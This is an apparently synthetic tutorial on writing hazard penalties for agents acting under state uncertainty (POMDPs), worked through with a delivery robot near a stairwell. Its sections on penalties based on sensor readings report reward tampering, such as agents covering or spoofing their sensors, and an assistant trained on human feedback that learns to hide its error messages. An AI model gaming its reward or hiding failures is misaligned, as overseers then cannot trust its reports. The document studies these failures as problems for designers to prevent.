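# Designing rewards to avoid hazard states when the current state is uncertain

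## Hidden states, beliefs and the basic decision problem

An agent here is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot. A reward function assigns a number to what the agent does and what happens as a result, and the agent chooses its actions to maximize the total reward it expects. The designer writes the reward function and can subtract a penalty for each hazard state, which is a state of the world the agent should avoid, such as being at the bottom of a staircase or in the path of a car.

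Avoiding hazard states is fairly straightforward when the agent can see what state it is in, but often it can't. Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray (2022), in the *Introduction* to their textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making*, mention a self-driving car whose view of a crosswalk is blocked by a parked truck. Driving on is harmless if nobody is behind the truck but could be fatal if somebody is. Usually nobody is there, so a car that always acted on the most likely state would nearly always be right, but it would still be dangerous. Poole and Mackworth (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence*, make the general point that an agent has to consider what may happen as well as what is most likely to, because some outcomes are much worse than others.

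A test problem in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) reduces the difficulty to one dimension. A robot starts somewhere between −10 and 10 on a line, with every position equally likely. It has to get within 1 of zero, and everything from 10 upward is unsafe. If the robot knew its position, it could steer towards zero. But if it is at 9 and believes it is at −9, it will head right, towards the supposed goal, and enter the unsafe area.

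In a physical experiment in *Think Fast and Far* (2026), a wheeled robot had to reach a goal on the far side of a walking pedestrian whose exact position it did not know. The experimenters set the pedestrian's pace so that a straight path would most likely end in a collision. A planner that ignored the uncertainty about the pedestrian's position steered straight and bumped the pedestrian. A second planner accounted for this uncertainty, but it made a long detour and ran into tables. A planner that accounts for uncertainty can therefore still be unsafe if it does so poorly.

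The designer sets penalties in advance for the actual states of the world, but the agent has only evidence about which state the world is in. The standard model for connecting the penalties to that evidence is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

### The parts of the model

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends the simpler Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent always sees the current state. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, borrows an old picture of an MDP as a frog jumping between lily pads. For a POMDP, he covers the pond in fog, so the frog no longer knows which pad it is on but can gather some information before it jumps.

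Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, set out the general framework for control theory, at about the time when, by Monahan's account, Drake built the first explicit POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought the model from operations research into artificial intelligence. Its parts are these:

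- A state s describes everything about the world that matters to the decision at one moment.
- An action a is something the agent can do.
- The transition function T(s'|s,a) gives the probability that the world moves to the successor state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier.
- An observation o is what the sensors return after an action, and O(o|s',a) is the probability of that observation when the action has led to s'.
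- The reward R(s,a) is the expected immediate payoff from taking action a in state s. Costs and penalties are negative rewards.
- The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its face value.
- The initial belief b₀ gives a probability to each state the agent might start in.

Kaelbling and colleagues list six parts of a POMDP and treat the initial belief and discount factor separately. Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati (2025), in *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning*, include both, for a total of eight. The difference is mostly one of presentation, but listing the initial belief is helpful because somebody has to choose it.

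The reward and the discount factor both matter for hazards. The reward depends on the true state, and the agent may never see it. In *Decision Processes*, a section of their textbook's later edition, Poole and Mackworth (2023) explicitly avoid assuming that the agent observes its reward. A robot can damage a floor, incur the designer's penalty, and learn nothing from it. Discounting gives future harm less weight. With γ at 0.95, a fall twenty steps from now counts for about 36% as much as a fall now. This can be reasonable, since γ can represent the chance that the agent is still running at the next step. If γ doesn't represent anything in particular, the designer has unintentionally given future accidents less weight.

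An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In an MDP, a policy maps states to actions, but an agent that can't observe the state can't use such a policy. Mapping only the latest observation to an action does badly because, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, a robot in an office building would then do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. The agent therefore needs memory. It could keep its whole history of actions and observations, but that history grows with every step.

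The agent can keep a belief, which is a probability distribution b(s) over the possible current states s, given everything it has done and observed. If the agent computes the belief correctly, it is a sufficient statistic for the history, meaning that more detail about the past would not improve the agent's estimate of the current state or increase its expected reward. A POMDP policy can therefore map beliefs to actions without reducing expected reward.

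Kaelbling and colleagues argue that keeping only the most probable state isn't enough, because an agent has to take its own degree of uncertainty into account. A lost robot, for example, may do best to look for a landmark before it does anything else. A single best guess with a margin of error isn't always enough either. Their office robot might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, and averaging those two locations would place it on a floor between them, where it almost certainly isn't.

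### A delivery robot near a stairwell

A delivery robot, for example, has lost track of its position. It is near a stairwell with probability 0.1 and far from one otherwise. It can choose among three actions.

| Action | If the robot is near | If the robot is far | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Falls downstairs with probability 0.5, otherwise delivers | Slides onto a wet floor with probability 0.2, otherwise delivers | None |
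| Detour | Takes a safe way round | Takes a safe way round | 4 |
| Look | Stays put; the sensor reads "near" with probability 0.9 and "far" with 0.1 | Stays put; the sensor reads "far" with probability 0.9 and "near" with 0.1 | 1 |

The trip ends after Go or Detour. Look does not change the state, so the robot can look any number of times before choosing either one.

The example does not use discounting (γ is 1) and does not need it. Poole and Mackworth explain that an undiscounted sum of rewards stays finite when the agent always has some chance of eventually reaching a state where everything stops. The one exception would be a robot that looked for ever, but no sensible policy includes this because the robot would lose 1 with each look, without end.

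In the example, Look only gives information, and Go and Detour only move the robot. Real actions usually do some of both, and a POMDP does not separate informing actions from moving ones. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a robot that moves forward may learn from the resulting crash that it is in a dead end.

### Updating the belief

After each action and observation the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

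b'(s') ∝ O(o|s',a) × Σₛ T(s'|s,a) b(s)

The sum on the right predicts how likely the agent is to be in s' before the observation is taken into account. Each term multiplies the old belief in a possible previous state by the probability that the action leads from that state to s'. The factor O(o|s',a) then corrects the prediction, raising the probability of states in which the observation was likely and lowering that of the others. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent computes the right-hand side for every s' and divides each result by the total to make the new probabilities add up to 1.

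In the chapter *Beliefs*, Kochenderfer and colleagues give the example of a baby who is either hungry or sated, each with probability 0.5. A hungry baby who isn't fed stays hungry, and a sated baby becomes hungry with probability 0.1. If the carer ignores the baby, the probability that it is hungry therefore rises to 0.55, and the probability that it is sated falls to 0.45. The baby then cries. Hungry babies cry 80% of the time and sated babies 10%, so the carer multiplies 0.55 by 0.8 to get 0.44, and 0.45 by 0.1 to get 0.045. Dividing 0.44 by the sum of these products gives a belief of about 0.91 that the baby is hungry.

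The prediction step leaves the robot's belief unchanged because Look does not change the robot's position. If the sensor reads "near", the product for near is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the product for far is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Their sum, 0.18, is the probability of that reading, and dividing each product by it gives a belief of 0.5 in each state. If the sensor reads "far", the products are 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for near and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for far. That reading has probability 0.82 and lowers the belief in near to 0.01/0.82, or about 0.012.

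Warnings about something rare are often false alarms, even from a good sensor. If a robot is near a stairwell on ten of a hundred trips and its sensor is right nine times in ten, the sensor will correctly read "near" on nine of those ten trips and wrongly read "near" on nine of the other ninety. After a "near" reading, the robot is therefore equally likely to be near the stairwell or far from it.

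Repeated readings are easier to follow in odds. The odds of near against far start at 1 to 9. Each "near" reading multiplies them by nine, and each "far" reading divides them by nine. Two "near" readings in a row therefore raise the belief in near to 0.9, while one of each, in either order, returns it to 0.1.

All this assumes that the sensor's errors are independent from one look to the next. If glare from a window fooled the sensor the first time, it will probably do so again, and the robot's belief will reach 0.9 without enough evidence to justify it. Kochenderfer and colleagues warn that the update depends on accurate transition and observation models, and they advise using simpler models with more spread-out probabilities where nobody knows the true ones well. They also advise spreading out the initial belief when there is little prior information. If the robot had started with a probability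 of 0 for near, every product for near would also have been 0, and no number of "near" readings could have raised it.

The best-known problem of this type is the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The reward is −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for opening the other door and −1 for listening, which identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. An agent that starts out completely uncertain does best in the long run by listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required margin rises to five. By Bayes' rule, the agent's confidence when it stops listening is about 0.97 in the first case and 0.96 in the second, so a less accurate sensor makes the agent listen longer but barely changes how confident it is when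 it opens a door.

Few problems are this small. In 1998 Kaelbling and colleagues found that their exact solution method became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations, and Kochenderfer and colleagues, in *State Uncertainty*, still describe optimal solutions as out of reach for all but the smallest problems. Even updating the belief can be impractical. In *Agentic Robotics*, a survey of robots that choose and coordinate their own actions, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the same Bayes update as the formal standard, but note that practical robots usually keep something else, such as a map or a memory buffer, which need not contain probabilities. This matters for avoiding hazards, because a map that marks a corridor as clear cannot also record a one-in-ten chance of a stairwell.

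### Uncertainty about the state and about the outcome

The robot doesn't know whether it is near the stairwell, and even from a known position, it doesn't know what the action Go will do. The belief b(s) represents the first uncertainty, and the transition function T(s'|s,a) represents the second. In an MDP, as Kaelbling and colleagues describe it, there may be a great deal of uncertainty about the effects of actions but never any about the current state.

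Designers also face uncertainty about the model and about how other agents will behave, as Kochenderfer and colleagues note. A basic POMDP leaves out uncertainty about the model. Monahan states explicitly that it treats every element of the decision process as known except the current state. The example therefore treats the robot's 0.5 and 0.2 as fixed, although the values might differ in a real stairwell.

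The chance that Go ends in a fall is the probability that the robot is by the stairs multiplied by the probability that Go causes a fall there. This is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 at the start, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 after a "near" reading, and about 0.006 after a "far" reading. Looking changes only the first probability, so a robot that was certain it stood by the stairs would still fall half the time if it chose Go.

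Looking does not by itself make the robot safer, either. The average of 0.25 and 0.006, weighted by the probabilities of the two readings (0.18 and 0.82), is still 0.05. If the robot will choose Go whatever the sensor reads, looking reduces its reward by 1 without any benefit. The reading helps only if it can change the action, for example if the robot takes the detour when the sensor reads "near".

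A designer therefore needs to know where a risk comes from as well as how large it is. Suppose a second robot knows it is near the stairs but has better wheels, so that Go makes it fall with probability 0.05. Both robots are then equally likely to fall if they choose Go. The first may have good reason to look before it moves, but looking would tell the second nothing new.

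## Writing the reward as a sum of hazard penalties

A designer can write the reward by listing the hazards, putting a price on each one, and subtracting that price whenever the agent ends up in it. Let Hᵢ be the set of states that make up hazard i, and let wᵢ be a positive number for how bad that hazard is, which is its severity. The reward for arriving in a successor state s' is then

R(s') = −Σᵢ wᵢ × 1[s' ∈ Hᵢ]

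The bracket 1[...] equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, so a state outside every hazard gets a reward of zero.

The delivery robot has two hazards. Lying at the bottom of the stairs has a severity of 100, and being on the wet floor has a severity of 5. The reward also subtracts 4 for Detour and 1 for Look. The formula scores successor states, while the R(s,a) of a POMDP scores an action in the current state. Averaging the formula's scores over the transition probabilities gives R(s,a). When the robot is near the stairs, Go makes it fall half the time, so R(near, Go) is −50. When it is far from the stairs, Go puts it on the wet floor a fifth of the time, so R(far, Go) is −1.

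### Where the list of hazards comes from

Robotics researchers have borrowed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a procedure safety engineers use to list hazards. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts from losses, meaning anything the people involved find unacceptable, such as an injury, a damaged vehicle or a failed mission. It defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. A chemical plant that releases toxic material is in a hazard state even if the wind carries the material away from the nearest town, because the engineers can control the release but not the wind.

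A hazard also has to be a state the system should never be in, not one it must pass through to do its job. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, even though it can lead to a crash, because aircraft are built to fly. Similarly, being near the stairwell is not a hazard for a robot that has to pass it to make deliveries. Penalizing the robot for being there would mostly teach it to make fewer deliveries.

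Leveson and Thomas warn against confusing hazards with their causes. For example, a vehicle too close to an obstacle is a hazard, and brake failure is a possible cause. In a POMDP, the causes belong in the transition function. If worn wheels make a robot more likely to fall, the transition function should include that higher probability, and the reward should penalize the fall rather than the wear. Dhyani, Wang and colleagues (2024) handle causes this way in *A POMDP model-based online risk mitigation method for autonomous inland vessels*. They identify factors that influence the risk to an unmanned vessel and use a Bayesian network to update the POMDP's transition probabilities based on those factors.

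The handbook tells analysts not to use the word "unsafe" when stating hazards, because "aircraft experiences unsafe flight" doesn't specify any condition. This advice also helps programmers, because a program can test whether s' is in the hazard set only if the set is defined by a specific condition, such as two aircraft being closer than a stated minimum. The handbook also suggests combining hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. *RL-STPA* (2026) applies the same criteria to agents that learn their own behaviour, and has engineers repeat the analysis as they retrain the agent. Repeating it matters because any hazard missing from the list has, in effect, a weight of zero.

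### Entering a hazard, staying in it and ending the trip

In the robot example, the trip ends after Go, so the robot receives the hazard penalty at most once. Many agents keep acting after a hazard, so the designer has to decide exactly what to penalize.

The formula above applies a penalty at every step inside a hazard. If the robot needs four steps to get off the wet floor, the total penalty is 20. To give a penalty of 5 for the whole slide, the designer has to penalize only entry into the hazard, when s' is in Hᵢ and s is not. The reward then depends on the previous state as well.

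A penalty for each step on the wet floor gives the robot an incentive to leave quickly, but it makes the total penalty depend on the controller's decision rate. If engineers raise that rate from one decision a second to ten, the same slide incurs ten times the penalty unless they also divide the weight by ten. A penalty on entry avoids this problem, but it gives a robot already on the wet floor no incentive to leave, and it applies again if the robot crosses a dry patch and comes back.

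The two schemes also penalize different quantities. Let N be the number of steps the agent spends in a hazard. Without discounting, the expected sum of per-step penalties is −w × E[N], so the per-step scheme penalizes the expected number of steps in a hazard. E[N] is at least as large as the probability of ever entering a hazard, because N is at least 1 whenever the agent enters. It equals that probability multiplied by the average of N when the agent enters.

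Suppose a robot falls down the stairs and lies at the bottom for 30 time steps until somebody picks it up. With a 0.05 probability of falling, the expected number of visits is 1.5, and the expected penalty is 150 instead of 5.

Penalising each fall once or penalising every step spent fallen can change which policy scores better. For example, one policy might lead to a fall on 5% of trips, with a rescue after one step, and another to a fall on 1% of trips, with a rescue after ten steps. The expected number of steps spent fallen per trip is 0.05 for the first policy and 0.10 for the second, so per-step penalties favour the policy with five times as many falls. That might be right for a hazard that does harm for as long as it lasts, such as a gas leak, but it is wrong for a fall, where nearly all the damage happens at the start.

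To penalize the probability of entering the hazard, the designer can apply the penalty w only the first time the agent enters. The total penalty is then w if the agent ever enters and 0 if it never does, so its expected value is w times the probability of entry. This makes the reward depend on the past, which the designer can handle by adding a flag to the state that records whether the agent has already been in the hazard. Each hazard's flag doubles the number of states, so ten hazards multiply that number by 1,024. The agent may not know whether it has been in a hazard, in which case the flag is another hidden variable it must have beliefs about.

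Ending the episode at the first entry has the same effect without flags, but it also removes all later rewards and penalties. If the robot loses 1 point for every step and has 150 steps to go, deliberately falling down the stairs for a penalty of 100 leaves it 50 points better off. If it earns rewards for deliveries instead, a fall takes away all its future rewards as well as the 100 points the designer specified. Ending the episode at a minor hazard is worse still, because a robot that slid onto a wet floor early in the trip could no longer receive the larger penalty for falling.

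An agent also gets no guidance on what to do after its episode ends. Leveson and Thomas include rules for limiting the damage once a hazard has occurred, such as detecting a toxic release and responding to it. If the episode ends at the release, the reward is the same whether or not the plant then sounds the alarm. So it seems best to end the episode only when the agent can't do anything more.

### Overlapping hazards and what adding assumes

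When hazards overlap, the formula adds their penalties. If the floor at the bottom of the stairs is wet, the total penalty for a fall is 105. This is harmless, but if the designer lists "robot at the bottom of the stairs" and "robot on its side" as separate hazards with a severity of 100 each, the penalty for one fall becomes 200, although nothing worse has happened.

STPA can catch this because Leveson and Thomas label each hazard with the losses it can lead to. In their aviation examples, leaving the taxiway and coming too close to an object on the ground can lead to the same three losses: injury, damage to the aircraft and dissatisfied customers. An aircraft that rolls off the taxiway towards a parked truck is in both hazards. A designer who finds two hazards with the same losses can merge them, or apply only the larger weight in states where they overlap. If the losses are separate, as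 when a falling robot also injures somebody, adding the weights is correct.

A similar mistake can occur when analysts split a hazard into more detailed ones. Leveson and Thomas divide "aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" into ten sub-hazards, including insufficient braking and steering off the taxiway. A reward that penalised both the original hazard and its sub-hazards would count one event several times.

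Adding the penalties also fixes an exchange rate between hazards. With weights of 100 for a fall and 5 for a wet floor, twenty wet floors are exactly as bad as one fall, and the twentieth wet floor is as bad as the first. Some designers would say that no number of wet floors could justify a fall, but no finite weights can express that. Even if the robot could never meet more than ten wet floors on a trip, so that their total penalty was always less than the penalty for a fall, it would still accept a 4% chance of a fall to avoid one certain wet floor, because the expected penalty from the fall is 4, which is less than 5.

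Eastwood, Alexander and Kelly (2016), in *Safe Multi-objective Planning with a Posteriori Preferences*, argue that adding hazard penalties to other costs loses information. An expected cost of 5, for example, could mean a 5% chance of a fall or a certain wet floor, and somebody who sees only the total can't tell which. Their planner assigns each hazardous state a severity, much like the weights here, but keeps the risk separate from the other costs. It produces a set of policies with different mixtures of risk and cost, and someone chooses among them afterwards.

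If the weights were exactly right, the lost information wouldn't matter to the agent, since both it and the designer would be indifferent between the two cases. But designers rarely know the weights that well. Eastwood and colleagues point to earlier work on robot navigation that gave a high penalty for entering hazardous states without a firm theoretical basis for the size of the penalty. A designer who prefers a single sum can at least record each hazard's share of it separately, so that people can check the agent's trade-offs.

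### Hazards far in the future

Discounting gives less weight to hazards that happen later. With a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 100 that is fifty steps away counts as 100 × 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7. A fall 59 or more steps away counts for less than a wet floor does now.

Discounting can reverse a decision. Suppose the robot can give up 4 units of reward now to remove a 5% chance of a fall fifty steps later. Without discounting, this reduces the expected penalty by 5, so it is worthwhile. With discounting, the reduction is only about 0.38, so the robot takes the risk. Discounting also rewards delay. If a fall is certain, putting it off from step 10 to step 50 reduces its discounted penalty from about 60 to 7.7, even though the damage is the same.

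Raising the weight doesn't solve the problem. A fall fifty steps away would need a weight of about 1,300 to count as 100 today, but a fall on the next step would then count as about 1,235. The discount factor also affects hazards that last. If the robot receives a penalty of 5 for every step on the wet floor and stays there forever, the discounted total is 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100, the same as the one-time penalty for a fall.

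Eastwood and colleagues object that there is no guidance on choosing the discount factor, and that multiplying by it repeatedly loses information about the future. Their model has explicit end states and an action that stops the process from any state, so planning can finish without discounting, as it does for the delivery robot. For agents that never stop, a discount factor closer to 1 helps a lot. At 0.999, a penalty of 100 that is fifty steps away still counts as about 95.

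### Penalties on the true state

So far the penalty has depended on the true state. This is what the designer wants, but it may seem odd to give an agent a reward it can't observe.

An agent that plans with a model doesn't need to receive the reward, because it can calculate the expected reward from its belief and the formula. Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save somebody in Africa. She will probably never see the result, but she can still act for the sake of it. Kosoy notes that replacing a hidden reward with its expected value, given what the agent has observed, leaves the expected total unchanged for every policy. A planner that trusts its model therefore loses nothing by averaging the hidden penalty over its belief.

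Learning is harder, as a problem described by Kosoy shows. An agent chooses between two actions, one of which is always right under one hypothesis and the other under a second. The observations are always the same, so the agent can never find out which hypothesis is true, even though it can make no irreversible mistake. If the right action gives a reward of 1, the wrong one gives 0, and the hypotheses are equally likely, the agent can expect 0.5 per round, while an agent that knew the true hypothesis would get 1. Averaging the reward over the hypotheses hides this shortfall, because both actions then appear to give 0.5 under either hypothesis.

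Kosoy's solution allows rewards to depend only on differences that could show up in some observation. For every such reward function, some experiment eventually ends and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward in the state where the experiment began. For example, suppose a designer did want to give the robot a penalty of 100 for being near the stairs. A penalty of 112.5 for every "near" sensor reading and a reward of 12.5 for every "far" reading gives the right average. The expected penalty is 0.9 × 112.5 − 0.1 × 12.5 = 100 when the robot is near and 0.1 × 112.5 − 0.9 × 12.5 = 0 when it is far.

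An experiment can do damage. Kosoy imagines an agent that makes paperclips inside a box with a shuttered window. Opening the shutter shows the agent what it has made, but also sets the machinery moving chaotically and ruins it. The agent therefore has to keep the shutter closed most of the time and rely on what it learned from earlier looks.

This approach has a problem with the most important hazards, those that destroy the agent. Kosoy's framework assumes that actions and observations continue forever. A simple way to represent destruction is with a special observation that the agent receives from then on, but all the states in which the agent has been destroyed then look the same and must have the same reward. A designer would surely want a robot that breaks at the bottom of an empty staircase to be penalised less than one that lands on a person. Kosoy discusses several ways around this,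 including a return to unobservable rewards without any guarantee of learning, and an outside adviser who already knows which actions are traps. For a robot near a staircase, the severity of a fatal hazard should therefore come from the designer's model, because the robot can't learn it by falling.

### Penalties on sensor readings

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal, which a program must calculate. In a simulator, that program can apply the formula directly to the true state, but in a real building it has only sensor readings, so designers may end up penalising readings instead of states.

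Penalizing a sensor reading can reward the agent for not looking. Suppose the designer applies a penalty of 100 whenever the delivery robot's sensor reads "near". Looking produces that reading with probability 0.18, so its expected penalty rises from 1 to 19. Going without looking produces no reading and therefore no penalty, so the robot will do that and fall downstairs on 5% of its trips. The corrected penalties of 112.5 and −12.5 don't fix this, because they still add an average of 10 to the usual penalty of 1 for looking. They work only if the sensor takes its readings regardless of which action the robot chooses.

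An agent may also be able to change what the sensor detects. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the reward a designer intends from the reward the agent receives, and studies agents that interfere with the information going into the reward function. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. In another, an agent earns reward for the diamonds it can see in a goal area. It gets the highest score by sticking little pictures of diamonds on its camera lens until they fill its view, then walking to the goal.

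Hazard penalties can give an agent a reason to hide hazards from its sensors. For example, a robot that loses points when its camera shows a staircase could avoid the penalty by covering the camera. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has some reason to leave a sensor alone if it also needs that sensor to navigate. That reason disappears if the reward function uses a separate sensor. A designer who adds a fall detector only for scoring should keep it out of the robot's reach, because the robot could disable it and still navigate.

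Their argument shows that such tampering may increase an agent's reward, but not that every agent will tamper. An agent must be able to tamper and must discover that doing so increases its reward. The robot that doesn't look needs no such ability, because it only has to choose Go, which is already one of its actions.

Human observers can cause the same problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare examples of an agent's behaviour, and a program infers a reward function from their choices. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when these people see only part of what the agent did. In the main example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide its error messages. If people are too ready to assume that no message means no error, the assistant learns to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,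 an agent that does best by the observers' standard but not by the true one must make its work look better than it is or waste effort on making a good impression. In small experiments, taking the observers' limited view into account led to the best policy in three of four cases where the usual method failed. This correction can't always work, because when two outcomes look identical to the observer, there may be no evidence about which one the observer would prefer. For example, an observer who can see the corridor but not the stairs won't penalise falls on the stairs.

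### Penalties on beliefs

The reward can also depend on what the agent believes, which Everitt and colleagues discuss as a remedy for tampering. A robot that has covered its camera knows it has done so, and if its model is good, it will still believe that the staircase is there. A penalty that depends on this belief therefore gives it no reason to cover the camera. The remedy requires the reward function to decode the agent's beliefs correctly. This is easy when the belief is an explicit list of probabilities, but harder when it is the internal state of a neural network. Further training could also change how the network represents its beliefs, so that numbers that once meant "probably safe" come to mean "probably unsafe".

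It matters a great deal how the penalty depends on the belief. An ordinary POMDP already has a reward for each belief, as Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, explain. It is the average of the state rewards:

ρ(b,a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s,a)

A ρ-POMDP extends the POMDP by allowing ρ to be some other function of the belief. The table below compares three such functions for the delivery robot, before and after it looks once. The comparison leaves out the penalty for looking.

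| Reward | Without looking | Expected after one look |
|---|---|---|
| −10 × b(near) | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| −10 if b(near) is above 0.4, otherwise 0 | 0 | −1.8 |
| −5 for each bit of uncertainty | −2.3 | −1.3 |

The reward in the first row is proportional to the belief, which stays at 0.1 on average, so looking by itself doesn't change the robot's expected reward. The second row applies a penalty when the belief reaches a threshold, which a designer might add as a warning level. A "near" reading raises the belief to 0.5 and triggers the penalty, so the robot does better by not looking, as it did with the penalty on readings. The third row uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, which is 0 bits when the robot is certain and 1 bit when two states are equally likely. One look reduces the expected entropy from 0.47 to 0.26 bits, even though a "near" reading would raise it to 1.

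If the reward is a convex function of the belief about the current state (its graph curves upwards), free information never lowers the expected reward. Araya-López and colleagues concentrate on convex rewards, partly because they suit reducing uncertainty and partly because existing POMDP methods can then solve the problem with limited changes.

Araya-López and colleagues designed these rewards for tasks where information is the goal, such as surveillance. An agent that has to locate a hidden object can succeed without seeing it, by checking every place but one. A reward function that depends only on the current state and action can't reward this success. The researchers acknowledge the objection that information is always a means to something else, so a properly defined problem would need only ordinary state rewards. They answer that designers sometimes separate gathering information from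 using it, because the designers don't yet know what they will find or what they will do about it.

For hazard avoidance, the objection seems mostly right. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Simplified Risk-aware Decision Making with Belief-dependent Rewards in Partially Observable Domains*, say that averaging state rewards makes it harder for an agent to actively reduce its uncertainty, and *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) describes state rewards as addressing uncertainty only indirectly. But a robot that has to avoid a fall should look only when looking might prevent one. In the table, the entropy penalty makes one look worth about 1.06, slightly more than the 1 that looking subtracts from the reward, so the robot would look even if it was going to take the detour whatever it saw.

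Information rewards are still useful when the agent can't plan far enough ahead to see the benefit of sensing. Eck and Soh (2012), in *Evaluating POMDP Rewards for Active Perception*, tested this in a simulated mining task. The agent gained 100 for drilling for the right mineral and lost 500 for drilling for the wrong one. Before drilling, it could take sensor readings of different quality, each with a penalty of 2 or 5. With state rewards alone, it almost always did better as it planned further ahead. With belief rewards alone, it performed about equally well at every planning depth, but at greater depths it earned less than with state rewards because it ignored the sensing penalties. A weighted mixture of the two did best, although Eck and Soh warn that the weight can be hard to set in advance. *Model Identification Adaptive Control with ρ-POMDP Planning* (2025) also uses belief rewards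 to balance learning about a system against controlling it.

A designer who adds an information reward to the hazard penalties should keep it small. Its weight sets another trade-off in the sum, between bits of information gained and falls. If the weight is too large, the robot will stay at the top of the stairs to gather more observations.

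## Computing an action's value from a belief

Suppose that the delivery robot can't look and has to choose between Go and Detour now. To find what an action is worth, the robot averages over the states it may be in, and over the successor states that the action may lead to from each of them:

Q(b,a) = Σₛ b(s) Σₛ' T(s'|s,a) R(s') − c(a)

Here R(s') is the total hazard penalty for arriving in s', written as a negative number, and c(a) is the fixed cost of the action, which is 4 for Detour and 0 for Go. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, uses the same double sum but puts the cost of the action inside the reward. For Go it has two terms that aren't zero:

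| Current state | Belief | Hazard | Chance of the hazard from that state | Overall chance | Penalty | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.1 | Fall | 0.5 | 0.05 | 100 | −5.0 |
| Far | 0.9 | Wet floor | 0.2 | 0.18 | 5 | −0.9 |

Go is therefore worth −5.9 and Detour −4, so the robot should take the detour, even though it would deliver without mishap on 77% of trips if it chose Go.

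The robot's score depends on what it believes, so a robot that believed it was far from the stairs would expect a smaller penalty. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman argue in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* that the robot can't deliberately delude itself to get a better score, because Bayes' rule fixes its belief. This holds only if the transition and observation models are right.

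### Acting on the most likely state

A simpler rule is to pick the most likely state and act as if it were certain. The robot is probably far from the stairs, where Go has a penalty of 1 on average and Detour has a penalty of 4. Under this rule, the robot therefore chooses Go and falls on 5% of its trips.

Raising the penalty for a fall, even to a million, would not stop the most-likely-state rule from choosing Go. Falls happen only near the stairs, and the rule ignores what could happen there until p, the belief in near, passes 0.5. It then switches to Detour. The averaged value of Go is −1 − 49p, which drops below Detour's −4 once p passes about 0.061. Between 0.061 and 0.5, the rule sends the robot ahead when it should go round.

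The rule also gives the agent no reason to learn more about the state. *Timely Monitoring of Dynamic Sources with Observations from Multiple Wireless Sensors* (2020) describes this problem in cameras that track automated vehicles. If the most likely state puts every vehicle in a zone that no camera covers, all the cameras seem equally useless. The scheduler may then check a distant zone instead of the neighboring zones, where the vehicles are more likely to be. In some cases the belief never changes, and the agent stays stuck.

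### Looking several steps ahead

Looking has no immediate benefit, so a one-step calculation can't show why it is worthwhile. The robot has to include what it will do after the reading. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, does this:

Q(b,a) = R(b,a) + γ Σₒ P(o|b,a) V(b')

V(b) = maxₐ Q(b,a)

R(b,a) is the expected immediate reward, the one-step value above. P(o|b,a) is the probability of getting observation o after action a, and b' is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after that observation. V(b') is the value of the best action at the new belief. The equation weights each future value by the probability of its observation, adds them up, and discounts the total by γ, which is 1 for the robot. Go and Detour end the trip, so their value is just the expected immediate reward.

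The section on updating the belief has already supplied the numbers for Look:

| Reading | Probability | New belief in near | Value of Go | Value of Detour | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Near" | 0.18 | 0.5 | −25.5 | −4 | Detour |
| "Far" | 0.82 | 0.012 | −1.6 | −4 | Go |

The value of looking is −1 + 0.18 × (−4) + 0.82 × (−1.6), or about −3.03. This is higher than −4 for Detour and −5.9 for Go, so the robot should look. It then falls only if it is near the stairs, the sensor wrongly reads "far" and Go makes it fall. The probability of this is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, a tenth of the probability of falling with Go alone.

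The robot can look again, but another action has a higher value after either reading. After a "near" reading, a second look would be worth about −4.5, compared with −4 for the detour. After a "far" reading, it would be worth about −2.3, compared with −1.6 for going ahead.

The robot has to choose the best action for each reading before it averages the values. If it committed to an action before seeing the reading, looking would subtract 1 from its reward and change nothing, for a total of −5. Control engineers often accept this error deliberately to reduce computation. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) describes one such method, open-loop feedback control, which plans a fixed sequence of actions, carries out the first one, updates the belief and plans again. This takes less computation because there are far fewer fixed sequences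 than plans that branch on every observation. Under this method, the delivery robot would never look and would always take the detour, which is safe but earns about 0.97 less reward per trip than the best plan.

### What a reading is worth

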